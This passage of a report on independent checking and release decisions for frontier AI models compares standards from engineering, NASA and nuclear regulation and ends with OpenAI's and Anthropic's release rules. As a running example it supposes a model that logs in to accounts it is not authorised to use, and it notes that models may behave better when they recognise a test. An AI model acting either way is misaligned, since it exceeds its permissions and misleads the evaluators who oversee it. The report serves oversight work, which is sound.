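| Independent department | No recommendation | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum in easier cases | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Minimum in harder cases | Minimum |

A second table with the same entries applies to the planning and operating stages. It uses the likely harm, from minor injury to "very many people killed", instead of the integrity level. A case counts as harder if the company has little experience of similar designs, or if the design is complex, new or not standardised. A new frontier AI model would meet all of these conditions. *Functional Safety Assessments*, by Yokogawa, which sells such assessments, gives the same pattern for the 2010 edition.

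IEC also deals with access, which IEEE's three grades leave out. Assessors must be able to reach everyone involved in the work and all relevant information and equipment. They and the managers responsible for safety jointly approve the assessment plan, which must list the resources the assessors need. Assessors must carry out an assessment before the hazard is present, and finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. But a company can choose a lower level of independence if it explains why, and one of its own departments can count as an "independent organisation" if the department's management and resources are separate enough.

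Carmakers use ISO 26262, which has four grades of independence. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a series on electronic parking brakes, describes them:

- I0: the check is advisable, and if the company does it, a different person should carry it out.
- I1: a different person must carry it out.
- I2: the checker must come from a different team and have a different direct manager.
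- I3: the checker must come from a different department or organisation, independent in management, resources and authority over release.

The 2018 edition of the standard sets no grade for the final safety assessment at the lowest of its four hazard levels. It sets I0, I2 and I3 for the other three, in order of increasing hazard. Only I3 would remove a checker from the control of a manager who wants to ship the product. At I2, two team leaders with different targets may still report to the same head of department, who has promised a launch.

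### NASA's verification programme

NASA set up its Independent Verification and Validation programme in Fairmont, West Virginia, in 1993, after the Rogers Commission and the National Academies had called for stronger independent checks. NASA pays for the programme's core work from agency-wide funds rather than from each mission's budget, so a project manager who is short of money gains little by asking for fewer checks.

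The manager also does not decide whether the mission needs independent verification. NASA requires it for projects in its highest category, for projects in the next category whose payloads are in either of the two strictest risk classes, and for any other project that the responsible senior official at headquarters selects.

Verifiers can't look at everything in a mission. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* says developers outnumber them by "orders of magnitude", which suggests the ratio may be a hundred to one or more. Verifiers begin by assessing for themselves how badly each software function could hurt safety or the mission if it failed, and how likely it is to contain a hidden defect. They give the most attention to functions that score high on both, and change their plans as they learn more.

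They then negotiate a written plan with the project. The plan sets out what they will examine, how rigorously, and which requirements they will skip for lack of resources. The project's safety authority, who does not answer to the project manager, must agree to it. The negotiation gives the project some influence over the scope, but it also produces a record of what went unchecked, which is useful if someone later claims that the software passed every test.

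Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), a verifier who finds a problem writes it up as an issue. If the issue falls into either of the two most serious grades, another member of the verification programme reviews it before it goes to the mission. This review makes it harder for developers to dismiss an important finding over a careless mistake. The verifiers track every issue until the mission, the verification programme or both close it. That wording could allow a mission to close an issue by itself, although the issue stays on record. At major reviews, the verifiers also report serious open issues and recommend how to proceed.

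Some contracts let the company that builds the software choose and pay its own verifier. This worries NASA because the verifier works for the builder, and NASA, which has to accept the risk, may hear little about what the verifier found. NASA therefore uses a small surveillance team to make sure that somebody is checking the software and that the findings reach NASA. Team members attend meetings between the builder and the verifier, read the verification plan and ask for any results they haven't received. They don't normally test the software themselves.

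### Does independent checking pay?

Supporters of independent verification say it nearly pays for itself. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, collected earlier studies in its favour. One, which Arthur had worked on, found that independent verifiers caught errors a full phase earlier in development and halved the effort of removing them. Another, by Radatz in 1981, reported that verifiers found between 50 and 89 per cent of errors before the developers' own testing began.

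Estimates of the cost of independent verification vary widely. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate that it adds 10 to 18 per cent to the cost of development. Florence (2012), in *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)*, warned that for complex and critical systems it can cost as much as the development itself. Radatz found that a project recovered 92 to 180 per cent of what it spent on verifiers if they started with the requirements, but only 20 to 28 per cent if they started when programmers began writing code. On a $10 million project with verification at 15 per cent, verification that started with the requirements would cost $1.5 million and save about $1.4 million to $2.7 million.

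NASA's own software researchers got a much less encouraging result when they added independent verifiers to two medium-sized flight dynamics software projects. *A Practical Experience with Independent Verification and Validation* (Page, McGarry and Card, 1984) compared the projects' productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance with those of two similar earlier projects without them. It found that the verifiers had neither helped the work nor improved the product.

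Neither four projects nor studies collected by advocates of the practice can settle the question. The results may even be compatible, since a verifier adds least where a good team is writing a familiar kind of program. But all of the studies counted errors and costs, and none tested whether verifiers who depend on the developers for money report fewer problems than they find. There is much better evidence on that from another field.

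### The Gujarat auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that are likely to pollute heavily must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who reports high readings can expect to lose the customer.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for two years. The remaining factories went on choosing and paying their auditors.

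The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- The auditor's fee came from a central fund and was the same whatever the auditor found.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of factories and repeated the auditor's measurements. The auditors knew that these back-checks would happen, but not where.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to those of the back-checks earned more.

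Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings lay just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors had decided on a passing result before measuring.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met a limit. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear once the regulator had accurate figures.

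Because the researchers assigned factories at random, the new system must have caused the improvement, but they can't say which part of it did. Random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks all began together, so auditors may have become honest because the factory no longer paid them, because they feared being caught, or both. The accuracy bonus started a year later, which hints at its effect, but by then the auditors also had a year's experience of the back-checks. A company that copied only the central fund might get much less than the 80 per cent improvement.

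The comparison with AI companies has limits. The Gujarat auditors ran small businesses that depended on repeat orders, whereas an AI evaluator has a salary and usually a professional interest in finding something. A second person can also measure the true amount of dust in a chimney, while two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behaviour was deceptive. The experiment is most relevant where an AI company picks and pays an outside testing firm. But a company could copy the back-checks internally at little expense by having someone outside the evaluation team rerun a random tenth of its tests each quarter and compare the results.

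### Three AI arrangements on the IEEE scale

IEEE wrote its scale for conventional software, but it can be applied to AI testing without much strain. Consider three hypothetical arrangements.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Nearest form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers belong to the group that trained the model, and its head sets their tasks and computing budget | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Embedded |
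| Testers report to a chief risk officer and choose their tests, but use the company's tools and ask the head of research for computing power | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Internal |
| A government institute tests the model before release, with its own staff, tests and budget | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous | Classical |

The second arrangement is probably the best that most companies could manage with their own employees, but its weak point is computing power. The chief risk officer can approve a test, and the head of research may then have no computing power free for it until after the launch. Giving the testers a fixed share that nobody in research could take back during a project would bring their financial independence close to rigorous. It would also leave fewer chips for the training teams in busy months, when they want all they can get.

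The government institute gets the highest grade in every column of IEEE's scale, but it could still receive the model only four days before release, in a version that refuses to attempt half of the tests. The scale has no column for access or time, perhaps because the customer for conventional software can write both into the contract. When an AI developer voluntarily invites an outside tester, the developer decides how much access and time the tester gets.

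### Computing power and access

An evaluator at an AI company usually has some freedom to design tests, but company safety policies narrow it by naming the dangers that matter most, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. An evaluator who is worried about something else has to argue for resources before there is any evidence to support the request. NASA's verifiers have an easier time because they assess the risks themselves before they start negotiating.

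Computing power determines how many times the evaluator can run each test, and some of the most worrying behaviour is too rare to show up reliably in a few runs. Suppose that a model logs in to an account it isn't authorised to use in one task out of every thousand. If millions of people use the model, it would do this every day. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tasks is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. With 100 tasks the chance is about 10 per cent, so about nine evaluators out of ten would miss it. It takes about 3,000 tasks to raise the chance to 95 per cent. A manager who cuts the budget from 3,000 runs to 100 will therefore probably keep the evaluator from finding the problem, without having to dispute any results.

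Long tasks make this worse. To find out whether a model can break into a company's network, an evaluator may have to let it work for hours with good tools, then try again with different instructions. If the budget covers only short attempts, the model may fail for lack of time, and the evaluator will record it as less capable than a determined attacker would find it.

The kind of access matters too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal during a test doesn't show whether the model lacks the ability. To find out, evaluators need a version without that training, called a "helpful-only" model. They may also need to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, or to retrain it slightly to see what a thief with a stolen copy could do. The research group normally controls all of this access. It can refuse access for respectable reasons, such as fear of a leak,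 and the evaluator then has to write "not shown" where a fuller test might have produced "fails".

### Testing the version that goes out

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Testers often start on one of these because the final version doesn't exist yet. Starting early gives developers time to fix what the testers find, which is also why NASA wants its verifiers involved from the beginning. But the developers may keep training the model for weeks afterwards and then add new tools, instructions or filters. Any of these changes can affect how the model behaves.

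In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had run safety tests on earlier checkpoints rather than on the models it released. A former member of its technical staff called that bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released versions. That may well have been true, but confirming it required testing both.

Under NASA's framework, when developers change the software, the verifiers assess how the change affects the checks they have already finished and plan to repeat any it might have invalidated. An AI company could do the same by rerunning a short set of its most important tests on the exact version it intends to release. If the results differed from the earlier ones by more than an agreed amount, the evaluators would repeat the full set. The company would have to agree on that amount before anyone saw the new results, because afterwards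 almost any difference can be made to look small.

### How long testers get

The best-known complaints about time concern OpenAI. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had limited safety testing of its GPT-4o model to about a week to meet a launch date in May. The newspaper's sources said staff were invited to the launch party before the tests were complete. "We basically failed at the process", one of them said. OpenAI denied cutting corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

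The Financial Times article of April 2025 described a longer decline in testing time. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but OpenAI gave some testers of o3 less than a week. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

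Both articles relied mainly on anonymous sources, and OpenAI's answer deserves some weight. A computer can now run in an afternoon tests that once took a team weeks. Designing a new test for an unexpected danger is much harder to speed up, and so is reading transcripts carefully to see whether the model or the test was at fault. Those steps are the most likely to reveal an unexpected failure, and they tend to be cut first when the schedule is shortened.

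By 2026, the EU Code of Practice included an appendix calling for evaluators to have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The appendix gives 20 business days as an indication of what is appropriate for most of the risks and methods it covers, which on paper is a large improvement on less than a week. It also calls for enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and for access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, including a helpful-only version if one exists.

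Outsiders cannot easily tell how far practice has followed, because companies do not routinely publish how many days each group of testers had with a model. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests only that its testers had long enough to find serious failures.

The Code also leaves control of these resources with the company. It does not require evaluators to hold the budget, and a manager can decide when the 20 days begin. If they begin with an early checkpoint and the final version arrives three days before the launch, the company can report four weeks of testing even though its evaluators had the final version for only three days. A safer rule would start the 20 days when evaluators receive the release version, and delay the launch if that version is late.

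## Holds, burden of proof and overrides

Even if evaluators have enough time, run the right tests and record a clear failure, the company may still launch the system the next morning. Whether it does depends on how much force its rules give to a negative finding.

### Five degrees of force

| Force | Effect on the release | Who can undo it | What that costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | None, unless the decision-maker acts on it | The decision-maker | Nothing |
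| Required reply | The decision-maker must answer first | The decision-maker | A written reason that others can read later |
| Hold until resolved | The release stops until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it | A person named in the rules | A fix and a retest, or a signed justification |
| Required signature | No release until the verifier signs | A superior who signs instead, or who replaces the verifier | A visible break with normal procedure |
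| Veto | No release | Only the board, by changing the rule | An open change of rules with the finding on the table |

A required signature helps verifiers who have run out of time, because an unfinished test blocks the launch just as a failed one does. It also puts all the pressure on one person, and managers may find someone else to sign. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the Kennedy Space Center, declined to sign the recommendation to launch, so Kilminster signed it in Utah.

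The strength of a hold depends on who can lift it. If the head of product can lift it alone, the hold only requires a reply and causes a short delay.

### How the nuclear industry stops work

The nuclear industry has unusually detailed rules about holds. Many of them are in NQA-1, a quality assurance standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. EFCOG, a group of contractors that work for the US Department of Energy, has set the 2008 and 2017 editions side by side. When a part fails inspection, staff tag it and, where practical, move it to a marked hold area. The company must then control any further processing, delivery, installation or use until authorised staff approve a "disposition", which is a decision about what to do with the part. There are four common ones:

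- Rework: staff correct the part until it meets the original requirement, and inspectors check it again by the original criteria.
- Repair: staff make the part fit for its job, although it still does not meet the original requirement. Inspectors use the original criteria unless the disposition sets others.
- Use as is: the part stays as it is, and someone justifies this in writing.
- Reject: the company does not use the part.

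These categories fit AI models quite well. If the developers of the model that logged in to accounts without authorisation retrain it until it passes the same tests, that is rework. If they add a filter that blocks the logins, that is a repair, because the model still tries to log in. AI developers tend to call both "mitigations", which makes it hard to tell whether the model now meets the requirement.

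A decision to repair a part or use it as is needs a documented technical justification. If the part departs from a design requirement, the decision must also go through controls like those for the original design. Under the 1989 and 2000 editions, which EFCOG has also compared, the supplier can propose either option, but only the purchaser can approve it. In an AI company, the developers could likewise propose a filter, but someone else would have to accept it.

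The NRC's *Checklist for Evaluating Acceptance of Quality Assurance Elements*, part of its guidance for reviewing licence applications, requires designated quality assurance staff who are "sufficiently free from direct pressures" to have written responsibility for stopping unsafe work and controlling operations until the conditions are corrected. The company must identify the positions with this power and have a way to settle disputes between quality assurance and other departments. In some companies' programmes, an employee at any level can start a stop-work order, but a manager has to issue it.

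The people who lift a hold are often not the ones who called it. The NRC expects procedures to name who reviews a nonconforming item and who has authority over its disposition, and expects a signature. NQA-1 also requires the people evaluating the item to be competent in that specific area and have access to the background information. Verifiers must keep the item under control until someone makes a proper decision. An inspector therefore has strong power to stop work but limited power to decide what happens next. This makes it easier to call a stop, because the inspector doesn't have to decide whether the plant can afford to scrap the part.

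The practice is still current. The NRC's *Nonconforming materials, parts, or components*, a rule for storing spent fuel and related waste, requires documented procedures for the same four outcomes. Constellation's *Restoration Quality Assurance Program* (2024), written for the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island, has a separate chapter on nonconforming items.

AI models are harder to hold than steel parts. A valve in a locked cage is out of use, but a company can hold back a model's public launch while hundreds of employees go on using copies of it. The company therefore has to specify which uses the hold stops. A hold matters most before an irreversible step. The NRC checklist allows a company to postpone checking a design if it documents why and keeps track of the unchecked part, but construction should not pass the point where the installation becomes irreversible. An AI company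 can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but not one whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) people have already downloaded.

### What 20 clean trials prove

A company also needs a rule for cases in which the verifiers have found nothing wrong but have not tested much. Suppose that a model may fail no more than 5 per cent of the time at some task. Testers run 20 independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

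(1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The testers therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 14 per cent, almost three times the limit. They would need 59 clean trials to bring the bound below 5 per cent, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound.

Suppose that two companies each run 20 trials of a model with no failures. The first company releases a model unless its verifiers show that the failure rate is above 5 per cent. These trials don't show that, so the company releases the model. The second company releases a model only if somebody shows that the rate is below 5 per cent. The upper bound on the failure rate is 14 per cent, so the company holds the model back.

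A model can also fail several trials without this proving that it is dangerous. If the company that demands proof of danger also wants 95 per cent confidence, its verifiers need four failures in 20 trials. Three are not enough, because a model exactly at the limit fails at least three times in about 8 per cent of such tests. The company would therefore release a model that had failed 15 per cent of its trials.

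Demanding proof of safety can also hold back models that meet the limit. A model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the limit, has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. A larger test, with 93 trials and one permitted failure, is fairer because the bound remains just below 5 per cent and the 1 per cent model passes about three times out of four.

The company has to choose between these tests in advance. If the testers can run another 34 trials after seeing one failure in the first 59, a model exactly at the limit gets two chances to pass. Its overall chance of passing rises from at most 5 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

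How much proof to demand depends on what a mistake would cost. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a model that causes harm at an unacceptable rate *p* with one that does so half as often. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the model is the worse one have changed by a factor of

((1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2))ⁿ

If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the two possibilities seemed equally likely before testing, the clean trials have to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 trials if *p* is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. The rarest harms would require too many trials to run, and Kaur argues that companies should then admit that clean tests can't certify the model and state what other evidence they are relying on.

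### Why AI tests break the assumptions

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the model has the same chance of failing in each, that the scoring catches every failure, and that the test resembles real use. AI evaluations often break several of these assumptions at once.

Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that handles one version of a prompt tends to handle similar ones. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group of similar prompts and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 59 clean prompts count as about 31 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 5 to about 9 per cent. The correction is approximate, but correlation always makes a clean result less informative.

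A failure rate also depends on whether it counts prompts or responses. In Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, four of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a refusal. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not publish how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Kaur points out that the published figure therefore does not give the rate at which users would receive harmful responses.

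Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries to see how closely tests resemble real use. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, though, and the test prompts may be closer to what attackers write.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, in which case more trials of the same kind tighten the bound without making it more accurate. Each bound covers only the failure the testers looked for. Traditional safety cases list all hazards before a system operates, but *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls this infeasible for AI, because some capabilities and risks emerge only in tests that resemble deployment, or later.

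Skilled attackers partly make up for a small number of trials. An expert who tries a hundred approaches has run only one trial if each approach builds on the last. But Kaur calculates that if such a campaign would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a harm that occurs once in a thousand. To know those percentages, the company has to try the attack on models already known to be safe or unsafe, and companies almost never report the results.

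### Davis-Besse

The dispute over Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, is one of the best-documented disputes about the burden of proof. In August 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was worried about cracks in the nozzles through which control rods enter the reactor vessel. A bad enough crack could eject a nozzle and let cooling water escape. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait.

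Davis-Besse's owner wanted to delay the inspection until the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later, the director of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise date of 16 February, with some extra precautions. The inspection found cracks of the kind the staff had predicted. It also led to the discovery of a large cavity, which nobody had predicted, where leaking boric acid had eaten into the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

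The NRC's Inspector General concluded that the agency seemed to have informally begun to demand "absolute proof of a safety problem" before it would shut a plant. The proper test was whether the agency still had reasonable assurance of safety. Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, rejected this conclusion on behalf of the commissioners, arguing that the NRC had always allowed plants to justify a later date, that the cracks had proved to be within the predicted range, and that it was unfair to judge the decision by corrosion nobody then knew about. The hindsight point is a good one. But Meserve also acknowledged that the staff could not have based an order on a breach of the plant's technical specifications without a known leak, and the best way to find a leak was the inspection the owner wanted to postpone. Columbia's engineers were in much the same position when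 they needed pictures to justify requesting pictures. According to Meserve, the NRC staff had intended to base the order on other grounds, which did not require proof.

The reply also relied on the "unanimous agreement" of the expert staff that the delay raised no significant safety concern. Six weeks later Long (2003), an NRC risk analyst and one of the staff who had dissented, complained to the commissioners in *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent* that various parties had described the disagreement inaccurately. In *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC's risk estimate had been flawed and too low. Even that estimate was above the level of risk the agency generally accepted.

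### What a sound override contains

Some overrides are justified, and the record of Davis-Besse suggests what one should include:

- Criteria fixed before testing. The NRC had picked 31 December because it was practical, and its staff struggled when asked why that date was any safer than 1 January. People can attack almost any limit this way once they know which side of it they are on.
- A named person who accepts the risk. If "leadership" decided, nobody has to answer for the decision later.
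- Written reasons, finished before the release. The NRC documented its reasons for the Davis-Besse decision about a year late, and Meserve accepted that the staff should have done so sooner.
- The original finding, unaltered. The person overriding it may attach a reply but may not edit it. Had the Davis-Besse file included each analyst's view in the analyst's own words, there would have been less room to argue about who had dissented.
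- Notice to the board, with the finding attached.
- An expiry date, after which the override lapses unless somebody signs a new one.

All this might fit on a page for the model that logs in to other people's accounts. The requirement was no unauthorised logins in 3,000 tasks, and the evaluators saw four. The chief executive releases the model to business customers for 60 days because a filter now blocks the logins, and the board gets the evaluators' report the same day. If the developers have not fixed the model by day 60, the company withdraws it or the chief executive signs again.

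A waiver needs more care than an override because a waiver removes the requirement for that case, and the verifiers may then have nothing to report. An override leaves the requirement in place, so the model still fails it.

### How exceptions become normal

NASA waived its launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters for six flights in a row. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why competent people had done this and found little deliberate rule-breaking. In her account, engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, formally acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk before the shuttle flew. When it came back safely, the damage they had accepted became part of normal experience. They compared the next case of erosion with the previous ones, although the original design had allowed for none. Vaughan called this the normalisation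 of deviance.

People at each step had reasons and wrote many of them down, so written reasons alone do not prevent it. The safe flights were also weak evidence of safety. If we treat flights as independent trials, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the chance of losing a shuttle on each flight is 39 per cent after six flights without a disaster, and 12 per cent after all 24 flights before Challenger.

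An expiry date interrupts a series of repeated overrides only if the person renewing the override has to compare the system with the original requirement, not with what the company accepted last time. The company could also send each renewal to someone more senior. After the Columbia accident, the investigation board wanted to take the authority to grant waivers away from the shuttle programme. Sometimes the requirement is too strict, and the company should then change it openly for every model instead of repeatedly waiving it.

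### Counting the findings

Under the NRC checklist, quality assurance staff look for trends in reports of nonconforming items and report significant results to senior managers. An AI company could do the same with its negative findings. Suppose that about 10 per cent of the systems it reviews have a serious defect and that reviewers always recognise one. The chance that 40 independent reviews produce no negative findings is then 0.9⁴⁰, about 1.5 per cent. A board that sees such a record should ask whether somebody is softening the findings or leaving out the tests most likely to fail.

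There are innocent explanations:

- The developers may be better than the board assumes. If only 2 per cent of systems have serious defects, 40 clean reviews are unremarkable, with a probability of 45 per cent.
- Developers may ask evaluators for informal advice and fix the problems before the formal review. This is a good way to work, but it keeps the findings out of the count.
- The reviews may not be independent. Forty reviews of small updates to three models are closer to three reviews than to 40.

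Reviewers may also miss defects by honest mistake. If they catch only half of them, the probability of a clean record rises to 13 per cent. The board could check how often reviewers miss defects by occasionally giving them a model with a known flaw without telling them, much as the Gujarat researchers sent people to repeat the auditors' measurements.

The small number of reviews limits all of this. At a defect rate of 10 per cent, the probability of an unbroken run of clean reviews drops below 5 per cent only after 29 reviews, which would take a company with five major releases a year almost six years. Counting overrides may give an earlier warning. If verifiers have recorded eight negative findings and executives have overridden all eight, either the tests are badly designed or the executives have stopped taking them seriously.

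### The case against a veto

The risk that findings will be softened, ignored or overridden is a reason to give verifiers a veto. But a veto would make false alarms much more damaging, because no executive could correct them. The 59-trial test would mistakenly stop a model with a 1 per cent failure rate almost half the time. Larger tests reduce the problem, as does a quick retest by a second team.

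Verifiers may also become too cautious. They will be blamed if a model they approved causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will blame them if a useful medical tool comes out three months late. Fixing the criteria in advance helps, because verifiers then report whether the model met the limit instead of deciding how safe is safe enough. It helps less with "not shown" findings, where a cautious verifier can always ask for another test. A veto might instead make verifiers more lenient, because someone who knows that the word "fails" will cancel a launch has a strong reason to write "some concerns remain".

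A veto can also blur responsibility, because an executive whose model causes harm can point out that the safety team approved it. The nuclear division of labour largely avoids this, because the inspector stops the work and a named person signs for what happens next.

AI companies are likely to care most about competition. While one company holds its model back, a less careful rival may release something just as dangerous and take the customers too. This argument is sometimes correct, but any company, including the rival, can make it before every launch. Competition makes delay worse. In Kaur's calculation, if delay becomes ten times as bad, a missed danger is only ten times worse than a delay instead of 100 times, and the number of clean trials needed at a harm rate of 1 per cent falls from 915 to 458. Competition can therefore justify accepting less evidence, but not ignoring a failure.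 An override lets an executive make the argument in writing for a particular launch, naming the rival and the evidence that it is about to release.

For most findings, a hold that only a senior executive can lift, with the board informed, seems better than a veto. It stops the launch by default but still lets someone correct a false alarm. A veto makes sense in a few cases where the harm would be very large and irreversible, and where the company can define the failure precisely before testing. One example is publishing the weights of a model that has given testers working instructions for a biological weapon.

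## Who can stop a release at AI developers

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have all published rules for releasing powerful models. Under these rules, executives decide whether to release a model, and evaluators have no veto. The companies differ in how hard they make it for executives to go ahead despite a bad evaluation result, and in whether anyone above those executives finds out. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detail.

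### OpenAI's route from evaluator to chief executive

OpenAI's main rules are in its Preparedness Framework, which it introduced in December 2023 and revised in April 2025. The framework defines dangerous levels of ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Evaluators test whether a model has reached one of these levels and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior OpenAI staff, reviews their reports and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, as AiNews explained when the revised version came out.

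Under Appendix B of the 2025 version, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on whether to release the model and accepts whatever risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group advises on the decision but can't block a launch by withholding its recommendation, because leadership can decide without it.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU Code of Practice, adds a firmer rule. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy it until further safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level. When OpenAI does deploy a model, it documents why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable changes could undermine that reasoning, drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations.

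The newer framework doesn't name the person who judges what is acceptable. It refers readers to Appendix B, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer one. In effect, the chief executive can lift OpenAI's hold on a release without the agreement of safety staff by deciding, with written reasons, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

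OpenAI is stricter about the burden of proof. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. It also treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get better performance from it. Both practices help evaluators who run out of time, because an unfinished test can still lead to stronger safeguards.

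These practices apply to dangerous abilities, but many negative findings are about behaviour, such as the evaluator's finding that a model logged in to accounts it was not authorised to use. OpenAI's risk tiers for loss of control describe what a model can do, such as reliably evade monitoring. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement, and none of them limits how often a model may exceed its authority. The evaluator's finding would be one piece of evidence in what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment", and an executive could discount it without breaking a published rule.

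### The committee that can halt a release

OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee with much more power than the Safety Advisory Group. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee. The company's leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members at that time were Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

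A committee of the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the OpenAI business, can require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This power became part of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when the company restructured in October 2025. The committee's chair does not sit on the board of the business. The power amounts to a veto held by directors rather than by the evaluators.

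The directors can stop a release only if they hear about the problem. The executives who brief them have usually just decided that the model is ready, and may describe a disputed result as settled. NASA's most senior shuttle managers had the authority to stop Challenger's launch, but nobody told them about the engineers' objections. OpenAI could reduce this risk by sending the committee the evaluators' own report and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation before each major release.

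Outsiders can't easily judge how the committee uses its power. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that the committee could ask the company to delay a release until it had added certain safeguards, but he would not say whether the committee had ever halted one, because its proceedings are confidential. If it has never intervened, the models it reviewed may all have been safe, or it may have seen only reassuring summaries of them.

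OpenAI also presents the committee with material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its approval. It publishes these changes, with reasons, within 30 days. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic sends its board more of the original material. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and requires the company to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Each report goes through four steps:

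1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report together with this feedback. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with any development or release that depends on it.
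4. They promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

Because the feedback goes with the decision, directors can read an evaluator's objection even if the two executives rejected it. But the directors normally receive it after the executives have decided, and the policy sets no deadline beyond "promptly".

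Anthropic also gives the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with few redactions to everyone with regular clearance, which lets many evaluators check whether their findings remain after editing. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed this commitment because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

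Anthropic does not time its Risk Reports to model releases. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer may approve the release of a smaller update between reports, and the policy does not require the executives to notify the board each time.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves releases, decides what the policy means in doubtful cases and makes sure the work has enough resources. A stricter scheme would give these jobs to different people. Jared Kaplan was already the company's chief science officer when he took the role in October 2024, so one of the two people deciding on a release was a research executive. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between this officer and the chief executive. Its wording suggests that both must approve, in which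 case the officer's refusal would stop the release.

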